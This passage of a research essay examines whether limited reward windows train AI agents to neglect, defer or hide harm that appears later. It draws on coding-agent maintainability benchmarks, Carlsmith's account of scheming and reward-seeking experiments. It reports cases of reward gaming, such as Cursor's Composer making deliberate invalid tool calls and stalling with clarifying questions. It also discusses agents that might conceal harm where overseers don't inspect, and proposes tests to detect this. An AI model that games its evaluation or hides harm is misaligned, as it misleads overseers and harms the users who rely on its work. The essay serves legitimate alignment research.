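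The continuations would have to be realistic. Most questionable actions do not cause a public scandal, so a model that always predicted one would usually be wrong. Scoring the model on the accuracy of its predictions also gives it less reason to express concern merely because raters like to hear it. The hope is that a model practiced in predicting these consequences would take them into account when it acts, even without being prompted. The proposal has no experimental results, and it acknowledges that a model might predict the consequences well and still not care about them.

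If the reward for the task still stops at completion, a model that predicts harm better is still not penalised for harm that comes later. Better forecasts could even make it easier to defer harm, as they would for the maintenance firm. The proposal identifies a similar danger, that a deceptive model could use its forecasts to avoid detection. To discourage deferral, the training would also have to count the predicted harm against the action that causes it.

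*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a related method that trains models to predict problems within a task. Before starting, the model writes down what knowledge it may need or what failures it may encounter. A teacher with access to a record of the completed run evaluates the same text, and training brings the model's predictions closer to the teacher's. The model thus learns to anticipate, from the task description alone, what was visible only after the run.

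However, the record ends with the run. This method could teach an agent to expect that a test will fail or that it will need a particular fact, since those problems appear before the reward, but not to expect damage that nobody discovers until a month later, unless someone adds the later events to the record.

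## Coding agents and the costs they leave for later work

Software projects automatically record many of the events that follow a change, because each change becomes part of the code that the next one builds on. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs on their own, often train on tasks that end as soon as one change is finished. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends running a project's tests as the main reward when an agent fixes a reported problem. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its model Composer 2.5 partly on programs with a feature removed. The model had to rebuild the feature and was rewarded based on tests.

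A change can pass its tests and still make the program harder to work on. Programmers call this added difficulty technical debt, a term Ward Cunningham coined in 1992. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) recounts that he compared releasing code that is not quite right to taking out a loan, with interest due on every later change. The paper also cites a finding that developers waste an average of 23% of their time on technical debt.

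Suppose a developer saves an hour by copying a block of code instead of writing a shared function. Each later change takes ten minutes longer because someone has to make it in both places, so six changes use up the hour saved. Copying can still be sensible, for instance in a prototype that nobody will change six times. But an agent whose reward depends only on the first change's tests has no reason to consider how many changes will follow.

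### The same task from two starting points

An agent might fail a later task because the task is hard or because earlier changes left the code in a bad state. To separate the two, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, ran each later task twice. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. An episode consists of three real changes from a project's history, in their original order:

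1. The agent makes the first change, starting from the developers' code.
2. It attempts the second change twice, once on top of the developers' first change and once on top of its own.
3. It attempts the third change in the same two ways, on top of the developers' two earlier changes or its own two.

Tests hidden from the agent check each change. The agent starts each attempt with no memory of the last, so only the code carries over. The researchers also confirmed that the developers' changes, applied in order, kept all earlier tests passing, except for a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's own work caused the failure.

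Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two language models each. This gave 1,996 pairs of attempts at later tasks. In the table, an attempt succeeds only if the program passes the new task's tests and all earlier ones. In the last column, it only has to pass the new task's tests.

| Later tasks | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference in points | Difference on the new task alone |
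|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Agent's code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Same, without tasks already solved or impossible to check | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Agents solved fewer new tasks when they started from their own code, in all ten combinations of system and model. The average gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the later gap, because on the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

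Two-thirds of the later tasks started from agent code that already failed earlier tests, and the agents almost never repaired it. When the code passed those tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The +2.7 in the last row has a 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to +6.1, which is consistent with a disadvantage of at most half a point. On tasks the agents solved from both starting points, they typically used about 3% more tokens when starting from their own code, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

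This is good evidence against large hidden problems for later work, but only for small changes and short sequences. Half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and the developers' typical change touched 17 lines. Both attempts in a pair had the same task, so its difficulty doesn't bias the comparison. But the 619 pairs come from episodes in which the agent had done well so far. An agent probably writes its most awkward code when it is struggling, and most of that code is in the other group of episodes.

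### Failures that the first score already counted

One episode shows how an agent's mistake in one task can cause a failure in the next. The project reads patches, files that describe changes to other files, and the agent had to add a function that accepts a patch as a string. It split the string into lines and lost the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. The next task was to accept strings in another part of the program. The agent found its earlier code, copied the method and failed again. The same agent solved this second task when it started from the developers' code instead of its own.

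At the second step, the agent's code fails earlier tests exactly when the agent failed the first task. Agents passed the first task only about 43% of the time on average, so these failures were common. A score based on the first task's tests would already have counted them, so the agent gained nothing by leaving them unfixed, and they are ordinary errors rather than neglect.

Some failures at the third step may instead occur because the second change broke something the first had established. A score based only on the second change's tests can miss this. Pan and colleagues recommend running the tests of earlier tasks after every change, which would bring this damage inside the evaluation window.

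In another episode, the problem did appear later. An agent had to make a scheduling program work under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement under the old name for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the calls that its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, the project had gained new code that relied on the old name, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version. The agent may have neglected the wider problem, or it may not have noticed it.

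### Programs that agents build from scratch

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents design programs themselves, whereas in SWE-Maintain developers had already settled the overall design of each program. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and has to extend the code it wrote before.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to handle Python files, but later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every function will have to rewrite much of the program. The specifications describe only what the program should do, and the tests stay hidden. The standard prompt contains an instruction to write a program that fully meets the specification,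 along with the sentence "That is all you need to do."

Orlanski and colleagues measured the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few complicated functions. Each function gets a weight of

C × √n

where n is its number of lines and C is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with C above 10.

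For example, a program might have one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and ten functions that each have 25 lines and a complexity of 4. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones weigh 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5. If the agent adds its next feature to the large function, bringing it to 144 lines and a complexity of 30, erosion rises to 360/560, or 0.64.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. The model had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated nearly the same code for each of seven options.

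For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects at up to 30 points in their histories:

| Measure | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The growth rates are hard to compare because they measure different steps. An agent's step adds a substantial feature to a young program, while a step in the open-source projects is the interval between two sampled changes, often in a mature program. The agents and the developers also wrote different programs, so the table doesn't show what people would have written from the same specifications.

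Erosion was only weakly related to the difficulty of the next checkpoint. Its correlation was −0.018 with the next pass rate and 0.167 with the next checkpoint's cost. Program length predicted that cost much better, with a correlation of 0.502. If technical debt means extra work on later changes, erosion is a weak measure of it, at least over the three to eight checkpoints in these problems.

### A planned comparison of development histories

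In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to compare agents and developers on the same tasks over much longer histories. Despite its title, the paper has no results yet because it is a registered report, which sets out the methods and hypotheses before the researchers collect their data.

The researchers will draw on a dataset of 450 established open-source projects with 63,586 releases and about 628,000 reported issues. For each issue they select, they will restore the code to its state before the developers' fix and ask an agent to write its own. They will use only fixes from before 2021, because AI tools are unlikely to have contributed to those. They will test GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5.

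The researchers will check whether the agents edit the same parts of the program as the developers did, and compare the fixes using 110 measures of maintainability, such as complexity and duplication. They will also estimate how quickly technical debt grows from one release to the next. They expect it to grow faster with agents.

However, the agents will never build on their own earlier fixes. The researchers will calculate the agents' history by adding up the differences between individual fixes. If ten agent fixes each contain one more duplicated block than the developers' versions, they will count ten more duplicated blocks in the next release. This method leaves out the compounding that Pan and colleagues observed, in which an agent found its own faulty code and copied it. Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is a first approximation.

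### Where the results agree and clash

In both SWE-Maintain and SlopCodeBench, many failures come from earlier requirements that the code no longer meets or never met. The best model in SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% when tests from earlier checkpoints were left out. In SWE-Maintain, leaving out earlier tests shrank the gap between the two starting points from 14.0 to 5.6 points.

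The results of SlopCodeBench and SWE-Maintain on code quality seem to conflict because the papers measured different things. SlopCodeBench measured erosion, which describes what the code looks like, and found the code getting steadily worse. SWE-Maintain measured what happens to the next agent that works on the code, and found no disadvantage once earlier tests passed. Pan and colleagues also found that none of six properties of an agent's change, including its size and complexity, predicted when it would hinder the next task, which fits the near-zero correlation in SlopCodeBench.

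Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) report a more direct conflict in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They removed the contents of some functions from real programs, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then attempted a follow-up task starting from the rewritten code and, separately, from the developers' original. It succeeded less often with the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points.

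When the two starting points gave different results, starting from the developers' code worked better 64% of the time, though each attempt ran only once and one of the benchmarks had just 16 tasks in common across the models. Standard measures of complexity didn't explain this. The agents' code differed most clearly from the developers' in how it checked inputs and handled errors. For example, an agent's code might return an empty value where the developers' code raised an error that a later task could depend on. But a language model acting as judge linked only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such differences.

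The follow-up tasks in this experiment built directly on the rewritten functions, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain were unrelated to the earlier changes. Patel and colleagues also used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Either difference might explain why they found that code that passed its tests still made later work harder, and Pan and colleagues did not.

| Study | What the agent builds on | Measure of debt | Result |
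|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Its own or the developers' earlier changes | Success on later tasks | Worse only if earlier tests already fail |
| Patel and colleagues | An agent's or the developers' version of the same functions | Success on the next task | Usually worse, even if existing tests pass |
| Orlanski and colleagues | A program it wrote from scratch | Erosion and verbosity | Both rise in about three-quarters of runs |
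| Coppola and colleagues | The developers' code before each fix | 110 measures of maintainability | None yet |

Evidence from working projects is mixed too. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 37,623 proposed changes and found that developers reversed changes from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes written by people. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) found no link between agent use and how fast the structure of long-lived projects grew.

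Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show how much such results can depend on the method. They tracked 854,139 lines of code to see how long each lasted before someone modified it. When every line counted as independent evidence, lines written by the agent Devin changed sooner than human ones in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. That number fell to 3 when the analyses took into account that one edit often changes many lines in the same project. Code from agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

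### Neglect, inability or deferral

An agent might leave messy code because it cannot do better or because no one has asked it to. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) tested newer models on SlopCodeBench and two other benchmarks. After each change, the agent received a message listing any edited function whose complexity was above 6. A control group received only general advice on writing maintainable code.

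GPT-6 Luna's erosion on SlopCodeBench was 0.70 with the general advice and almost zero with the list. The other three models also came close to zero with the list. In runs that added a second list, of lines that the agent's own tests had missed, the researchers detected no effect on correctness for any single model, but they could not rule out a small loss.

So these agents could keep erosion low but usually didn't, which suggests neglect rather than inability. However, much of the improvement came from splitting large functions into smaller ones without simplifying the program. When the researchers merged functions used only once back into the code that called them, only 8–18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models. The agents improved what the message reported, but sometimes made other aspects of the code worse. When the message listed only untested lines, erosion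 went up for the same three models.

Instructions alone worked less well in SlopCodeBench. A prompt warning against common bad habits cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints the model passed every test at fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Most models given such prompts wrote cleaner code at first, but the code still deteriorated.

None of this is evidence of deferral. The agent that replaced `xrange` in only a few places did not move a failure from one task to a later one. The messages from Chapados and colleagues changed what the agents knew and were asked to do, but not how the models had been rewarded in training, so they can't show that short rewards caused the bad habits.

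An incident at Cursor comes closer because it involved rewards. Cursor also trains its Composer models on feedback from users. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, a course on machine learning, one model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and Cursor changed the reward to stop this. The model avoided a penalty by not acting, much like the program that paused Tetris, but it had not arranged for a bad edit to fail later.

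Cursor also tracks whether an agent's edits stay in the user's code, a measure that covers a longer period than tests run immediately after an edit. In a live comparison, a version of Composer 1.5 trained on user feedback improved this measure by 2.28%. But Cursor did not compare models trained with shorter and longer evaluation windows.

### The missing experiment

That comparison would start with two copies of the same model. Each copy would make one change to a program, and a separate agent, the same for both, would then make four follow-up changes. One copy's reward would come only from the tests of its own change, while the other's would also include the tests of the follow-up changes. The training would otherwise be the same.

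Suppose a quick fix passes its own tests 90% of the time and a careful one 85%, because the careful fix alters more code. After the quick fix, each follow-up change succeeds 50% of the time, and after the careful one, 60%. With one point for each successful change, the expected rewards are:

| Fix | Reward from its own tests | Reward including four follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.90 | 2.90 |
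| Careful | 0.85 | 3.25 |

The short window rewards quick fixes over careful ones, and the long window does the reverse. After training, researchers would give both copies new programs and have the separate agent build on the results. If that agent succeeded less often on code from the short-window copy, the shorter window would have trained that copy to neglect problems that appear later. If it did equally well on both, the problems that agents leave behind would more likely come from limited ability or from habits learned earlier.

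To look for deferral, the researchers would need tasks in which the agent can postpone a failure. For example, a program's storage might be due to fill up at the second follow-up change. The agent can redesign the storage, which is difficult, or enlarge it, which slows the program down and delays the failure until the fourth. If the reward covers three follow-ups, enlarging the storage would earn more, as long as the slowdown reduces the reward less than a redesign would. A reward that covers all four would include the delayed failure. If copies of the agent trained on three follow-ups enlarged the storage, and copies trained on four redesigned it or enlarged it enough to last past the fourth, their choices would depend on where the reward window ends.

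## From a finite training horizon to deferred harm: the argument examined

If an agent's reward stopped after three follow-up changes, enlarging the storage instead of redesigning it would be a sensible choice. Whether ordinary training produces agents that act this way is less clear. The case for expecting it rests on four premises:

1. Training counts only the consequences that arrive inside a limited window.
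2. An agent can move some harms past the end of that window for less than they would cost inside it.
3. Training finds the actions that move them.
4. The trained agent keeps choosing those actions in use, when people rely on its work.

The argument for deferral fails if any one of these is false. Neglect can occur even if the second and third are.

### Consequences outside the window

Training adjusts a model by repeatedly calculating a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model's internal numbers would raise its reward. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), in the section *Two concepts of an "episode"*, defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period cannot be longer than six months, because nothing that happens after 1 July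 can affect a gradient. On this definition the first premise is almost trivially true.

The period can also be much shorter than six months, and designers may misjudge it. People usually call some natural unit of work an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode and warns against assuming that results after it ends have no effect on training. For example, training rewards a language model for calculations at one word that help it predict later ones, so treating each predicted word as a separate episode would make the period seem too short.

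A better objection is that training already reflects human judgements about the distant future. Carlsmith points out that a company training a harmless chatbot wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade, and raters can reward that refusal within minutes. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how AI systems might come to care about the long term, describes a programmer who scores each new feature by guessing how many users it will attract. An agent trained on those scores could learn to forecast user growth and choose features to increase it. Language models also learn from text by people who plan years ahead, and may imitate their concerns.

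This objection defeats the premise as it stands, because training can penalize any late harm that a rater foresees. But the penalty depends on the forecast, not the harm itself. Carlsmith imagines an evaluator who can tell that a plan will probably make a company successful in three years, but can't tell whether it will do a lot of damage to others. Any harm the forecast misses goes unpenalized, so the agent still has a reason to sacrifice something to delay harm. The premise survives in a weaker form, in which training accounts for what happens inside the window and whatever people anticipate beyond it. Training therefore penalizes bombs much more reliably than slow damage to a program that looks fine today.

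### The price of moving a harm

Many harms appear too soon for the finite training horizon to matter. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that users of Cursor's coding model typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor can train on those responses and release an updated model every five hours. Jackson and colleagues argue that an attempt to cheat then works like a bug report, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it.

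Quick feedback protects strongly against harms that the agent cannot delay, such as an edit that stops the program from starting. It protects less well against harms that are easy to delay, because the agent has a reason to delay a harm that would arrive inside the window until after it. Ordinary maintenance offers many ways to do this. For instance, restarting a program that slowly uses up its memory puts off the crash without fixing the fault.

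The length of the window affects what share of harms the agent gains by postponing past its end. Suppose the agent loses 2 points for each day of delay and 20 points for a failure inside the window, but nothing for a failure after it. The agent gains from any delay shorter than ten days. If failures are spread evenly over a 20-day window, about half fall close enough to the end to be worth postponing. In a 200-day window, only about 5% do. A longer window makes deferral rarer, but some harms will always fall near the end.

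Jackson and colleagues expect users to check on agents less often as agents take on longer tasks in the background. Users would then judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. This feedback would cover more of the consequences, but it still wouldn't cover a fault that appears weeks after the user accepts the work.

### Finding an action that delays

Unlike neglect, deferral requires the agent to discover an action that causes a delay, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only actions that the agent has tried. Suppose a delay takes three particular choices in a row, and an agent at the start of training makes each of them 1% of the time. It would complete the sequence about once in a million runs. Over 100,000 runs, the chance of completing it at least once is about 10%.

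*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar point about cheating in general. It suggests that many current models probably finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them.

The odds are much better when a single step brings an immediate benefit. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its model Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty request to read a file. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. During training on real users' work, the model had found an action that removed a bad outcome from its score, although it had not postponed anything.

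A capable model might also skip the trial and error by working out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), for example, a version of an OpenAI model from late in training was asked for a random odd number, but the request came with a stray note describing a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

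To measure this tendency, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the company's leaders preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the first copy used list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points would measure how far the model followed the graders' preference over the leaders'.

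The gap tended to grow during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that left out safety training. In a separate check on an open model, gpt-oss-120b, the average gap rose from 33 points to 86 after Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained the model to cheat. The late version of o3 was also much more willing to break a promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost.

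A model like this could infer that late failures go unpunished without ever having benefited from one. But the invented documents were about what graders reward, not how long they keep watching, so the results don't show whether any model would use such knowledge to decide when to cause harm.

### Carrying the habit into use

Developers usually release a model with the parameters that training produced, so the behavior it learned carries over into use. An agent that has learned to enlarge storage whenever space runs short may keep doing so for a customer who doesn't score its actions, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

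Habits learned in training can depend on cues that are missing in deployment, though. The diving hopper relied on a countdown. The behavior of a model that aims for a high grade also depends on what it believes about its situation. If it believes someone will check its work after a month, delaying a failure by a week would not help it get a better grade.

The most serious objection is that a trained agent's goals need not have the same time horizon as its training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions behind reward-seeking models make several related motivations just as plausible. One of these, described in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, is a drive to keep influencing how the AI behaves after training, even if that means less reward now. An agent with that drive would treat the end of an episode very differently from one that only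 seeks reward within the episode.

### Goals that reach past the episode

Carlsmith illustrates the mismatch with a model that developers train to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. A model whose goal is to collect coins only during those ten minutes may do no better than one whose goal is to collect them forever. If both collect the same number in that time, the reward does not favor the first.

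One reason to expect the longer goal is that goals don't have time limits by default. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem. It may learn to want the problem solved, and a solution found after the five minutes would still satisfy that goal. *Non-myopia stories* adds that a goal with no end date is simpler, because the model doesn't have to represent when to stop.

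Training does discourage a long-term goal when it interferes with the task. The model loses reward if it spends its five minutes writing a letter asking the world to solve the problem within a century. Developers can create such conflicts on purpose. They could offer the coin collector fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and penalize it for accepting. Carlsmith considers this a reason for optimism as long as the model doesn't yet understand that it is in training. Once it understands this, it might decline the offer to avoid having its goal changed if it wants coins for ever.

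The time horizon of a model's goals may also be set in units other than calendar time. An assistant that always had 100 clicks to finish a task during training might learn goals that extend 100 clicks ahead. In use, 100 clicks could take ten minutes, or three days if the user takes long breaks. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely, since the episode ends at a calendar time that the model may not track.

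Carlsmith also considers whether training could extend a goal's time horizon because a longer horizon raises reward. Suppose a model is curious only about what it can learn within the episode, and this distracts it from its work. If its curiosity extended beyond the episode, it might do the work well to protect its chance of satisfying that curiosity later. But training proceeds through tiny changes, each of which has to improve the reward, and curiosity with a slightly longer horizon probably wouldn't motivate such a plan. He compares this to trying to turn someone who wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future with a tiny change to his brain. He doesn't rule out that training could do this, because people have often been wrong about what gradual changes can achieve.

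Carlsmith suspects that training models on episodes lasting a month or a year makes them somewhat more likely to develop goals with no time limit, partly because they get more practice reasoning about distant consequences. He describes part of this as a hazy intuition and offers no experiment.

### Learners that gave up reward for later steps

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, did test whether training can select for concern about later episodes. Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did at the step before:

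| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always costs half a point now and adds one point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects loses 0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so each step was in effect its own episode and the agent was supposed to defect.

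A standard learning algorithm almost always learned to defect. The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, judged by their reward at the last step. A learner's own earlier cooperation tends to raise its reward at that step, so the copying can favour cooperation even though no learner's algorithm counts future reward. Cooperation was most common with large populations and frequent copying.

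Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes learned to cooperate without any such copying. If the agent's previous action were random, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats itself sees cooperation mainly after cooperation, where it earns 0, and defection mainly after defection, where it earns −0.5. It can therefore wrongly estimate that cooperating earns more. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. But this required an unusual starting point, including one made-up memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a starting point, the agent always learned to defect.

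Krueger and colleagues could largely prevent the cooperation by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. Even then, cooperation reached 20% in some runs with small populations and very frequent copying.

These agents had only a single adjustable number or a pair of estimates, and had no representation of a later step. The experiments show that designers can't determine the effective window from the discount factor alone. How strongly this applies to large models is uncertain. Carlsmith notes that selection among whole models may be much weaker than the pressure from gradients. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that engineers select in a similar way whenever they compare training runs and keep the best settings, but that they probably compare too few runs to have the same effect.

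### Avoiding late harm or hiding it

An agent that counts later reward has less reason to push a loss into the next episode, but it may still gain by keeping the loss out of every score. Suppose an agent faces a loss of 10 and can pay 1 to move it into the next episode, or 1 to put it somewhere that no score will ever register. Its totals depend on what it counts:

| What the agent counts | Accept the loss now | Move it to the next episode | Hide it from every score |
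|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in this episode | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward in all episodes | −10 | −11 | −1 |
| All harm, scored or not | −10 | −11 | −11 |

Only the agent in the last row accepts the loss. A chatbot that had really learned to care about preventing violence would belong there, and it would refuse to help with the bomb whether or not anyone was rating the conversation.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender that resembles the case in the middle row. It was scored on how accurately it predicted which articles people would click. It could raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing users so that they became easier to predict. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Moving learners between environments did not help this time. The researchers had built the simulation so that recommendations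 would influence users, so the results don't measure how large such effects are on real news sites. They do show that selection for later reward can make a system do more of something that its score does not penalize.

An agent might also use its score as a means to something else. *Scheming AIs* uses "scheming" for performing well in training to gain power later. A scheming agent would behave well wherever people were checking, because getting caught could cost it the chance to act on its goals. If it caused harm, it would have a reason to do so where judges don't look, either after the evaluation window or during it, for example in a file that no reviewer opens. Unlike an agent interested only in its score, it might even accept a lower score to avoid suspicion.

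If an agent's goals extend beyond the training window, the simple argument for deferral is therefore weaker, but the agent is not thereby safe. How it treats late harm depends on which longer-term goal it has acquired, and good behaviour inside the window is compatible with all such goals.

### Telling the explanations apart

A failure that appears after the cut-off has at least four possible explanations. The agent may have made an error, meaning that it couldn't foresee or prevent the failure. It may also have neglected the failure, deferred it, or deliberately concealed it by placing it where the agent expected nobody to look. In each of the following tests, the environment must keep running well past the cut-off so that researchers can record when the harm arrives.

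| Test | Error | Neglect | Deferral | Deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train with a longer window | Harm mostly stays where it was | The agent prevents harms that now fall inside | Harm moves to just after the new end | Harm moves only if people also inspect for longer |
| Tell the agent when the window ends | No change | It may stop preventing harms due after the end | It pays for delays that last just past the end | It responds to when people inspect, even if the score is unaffected |
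| Raise the price of delay | No consistent change | No change, because it buys no delays | It stops once delay costs more than the undercount | It may pay more than its score can justify |
| Plot when harm occurs | No jump at the cut-off | A rise to the level expected without prevention | A peak just after the cut-off, above that level | Peaks wherever nobody inspects |

The test that deducts points for delay gives the sharpest prediction. Suppose a failure loses the agent 10 points inside the window and 3 if it comes later. An agent that defers failure to protect its score should accept a deduction of up to 7 points for a delay, but not 8. An agent that fails through error has no reason to change its behaviour at exactly that threshold.

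As with the maintenance firm's boilers, the baseline for the timing test is the number of failures expected without any maintenance. If that is 10 a day among 1,000 programs, a rise to about 10 once the window closes is consistent with neglect, while a jump to 40 would suggest that the agent had been postponing failures. But ordinary maintenance can also push failures above the baseline for a while, because it keeps some programs running that would otherwise have failed already. Researchers would have to check whether the agent chose short-lived repairs when lasting ones took little more effort.

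Deferral and concealment are the hardest to separate, since both can put harm just after the cut-off. One way to tell them apart is to announce a late inspection that has no effect on the agent's score. An agent that defers only to raise its score should ignore the inspection, while one that is hiding something should delay the harm until after it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes another approach, called an honest test, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks reward accepts, even though developers will then try to remove the tendency. A model protecting its long-term influence refuses, but so does a well-behaved one, so refusal alone does little to distinguish them.

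### Tests that researchers have run

The test with the most results is to tell the agent about the cut-off. Pardo and colleagues ran it on simulated robots, and several groups have since run versions on language models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round games and stated the number of rounds in the prompt. Two cooperating players get 3 points each, and two defecting players get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting against a cooperative partner therefore gains 2 points in that round, but loses 2 points in every later round if the partner retaliates from then on. Defecting in the last round avoids this loss because no rounds follow.

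Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than 54% of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 began near 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round. People in similar experiments usually cooperate between 10% and 20% of the time by the end. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round, so its cooperation could hardly fall as the end approached.

Gemini's switch has the same form as the Last Moment problem, in which an agent takes a gain once the penalty for it would fall after the end. The switch doesn't defer harm, because the partner suffers the loss immediately. The limit also came from the prompt, so the result doesn't show what window the model was trained with.

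To be sure that a known limit causes the switch, researchers have to test the same model on the same game with and without a known limit. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested the condition without one, hiding the length of a 15-round game from the players. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end. The models and prompts differed from Affonso's, so the contrast between the two studies is only suggestive.

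*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) did make the comparison within one 32-billion-parameter model. The model cooperated more when the game might always continue than when it had a fixed end. But it seemed to respond to the general description of the game rather than work out each move from the number of rounds left. The paper suggests that defecting specifically in the last round may require a larger model. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent did respond to the number of rounds left, becoming slightly less cooperative in the second-to-last round and purely self-interested in the last.

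A model can have information about a cut-off and still not act on it. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), each game had a fixed chance of ending after every round. An OpenAI model wrote that this chance was 75%, but still cooperated to build trust for later rounds that would probably not be played.

There is less evidence on the other tests. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) varied the length of a group task between 10 and 30 rounds and found that the most cooperative models performed about equally well across lengths, relative to the best possible score. But it did not vary the training, and the task had no harm that could arrive late. Hindsight simulation did change the timing of ratings during training, with results that fit neglect. Krueger and colleagues varied how much reward an agent gave up by cooperating in their small game, including versions where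 it gave up nothing or was rewarded immediately, to distinguish concern for later steps from chance. Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. Their method would also work with documents about when graders check. For example, one copy's documents could describe checks after an hour, and the other's could describe checks after a month.

The least explored test appears to be checking whether harm clusters after the cut-off, although companies that train on live feedback probably have suitable records. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, so the test would look for a cluster of failed edits soon after the first hour. Jackson and colleagues report how many more edits stayed in users' code after an update, but not when the other edits failed.
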